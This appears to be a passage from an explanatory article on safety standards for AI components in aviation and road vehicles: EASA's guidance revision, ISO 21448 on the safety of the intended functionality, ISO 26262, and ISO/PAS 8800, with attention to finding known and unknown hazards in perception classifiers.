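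EASA is also revising the guidance, though Issue 02 remains the latest final version for now. It accepted comments on the proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 and plans no further concept paper under its current roadmap. The proposal extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Rare inputs matter more in such systems because there may be no pilot there to notice an obstacle that the network misses with high confidence.

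### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken, such as when a camera works perfectly but the classifier doesn't recognise a pedestrian in the snow. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

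ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and show that few unknown hazardous ones remain. Cases selected from the grid of conditions and the experts' descriptions test known hazards, such as the pedestrian in the snow. Cases selected by outlier scores, surprise or disagreement between networks can reveal unknown hazards, such as the van that the classifier mistakes for a clear road.

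Once a person has confirmed the failure on the van, it becomes a known hazard that developers can try to fix. But the number of hazards found so far doesn't show how many are left. A long search that finds nothing new may mean that few hazards remain, or that the selectors can't find the ones that do. Developers need randomly sampled driving to estimate the remainder, and they have to set and justify the level of risk they will accept.

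ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, lists it as a 2024 document titled "Road vehicles — safety and artificial intelligence". PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. ISO reviews each one within three years, and can then extend it once, develop it into another type of document or withdraw it. For ISO/PAS 8800, that decision is due by the end of 2027.
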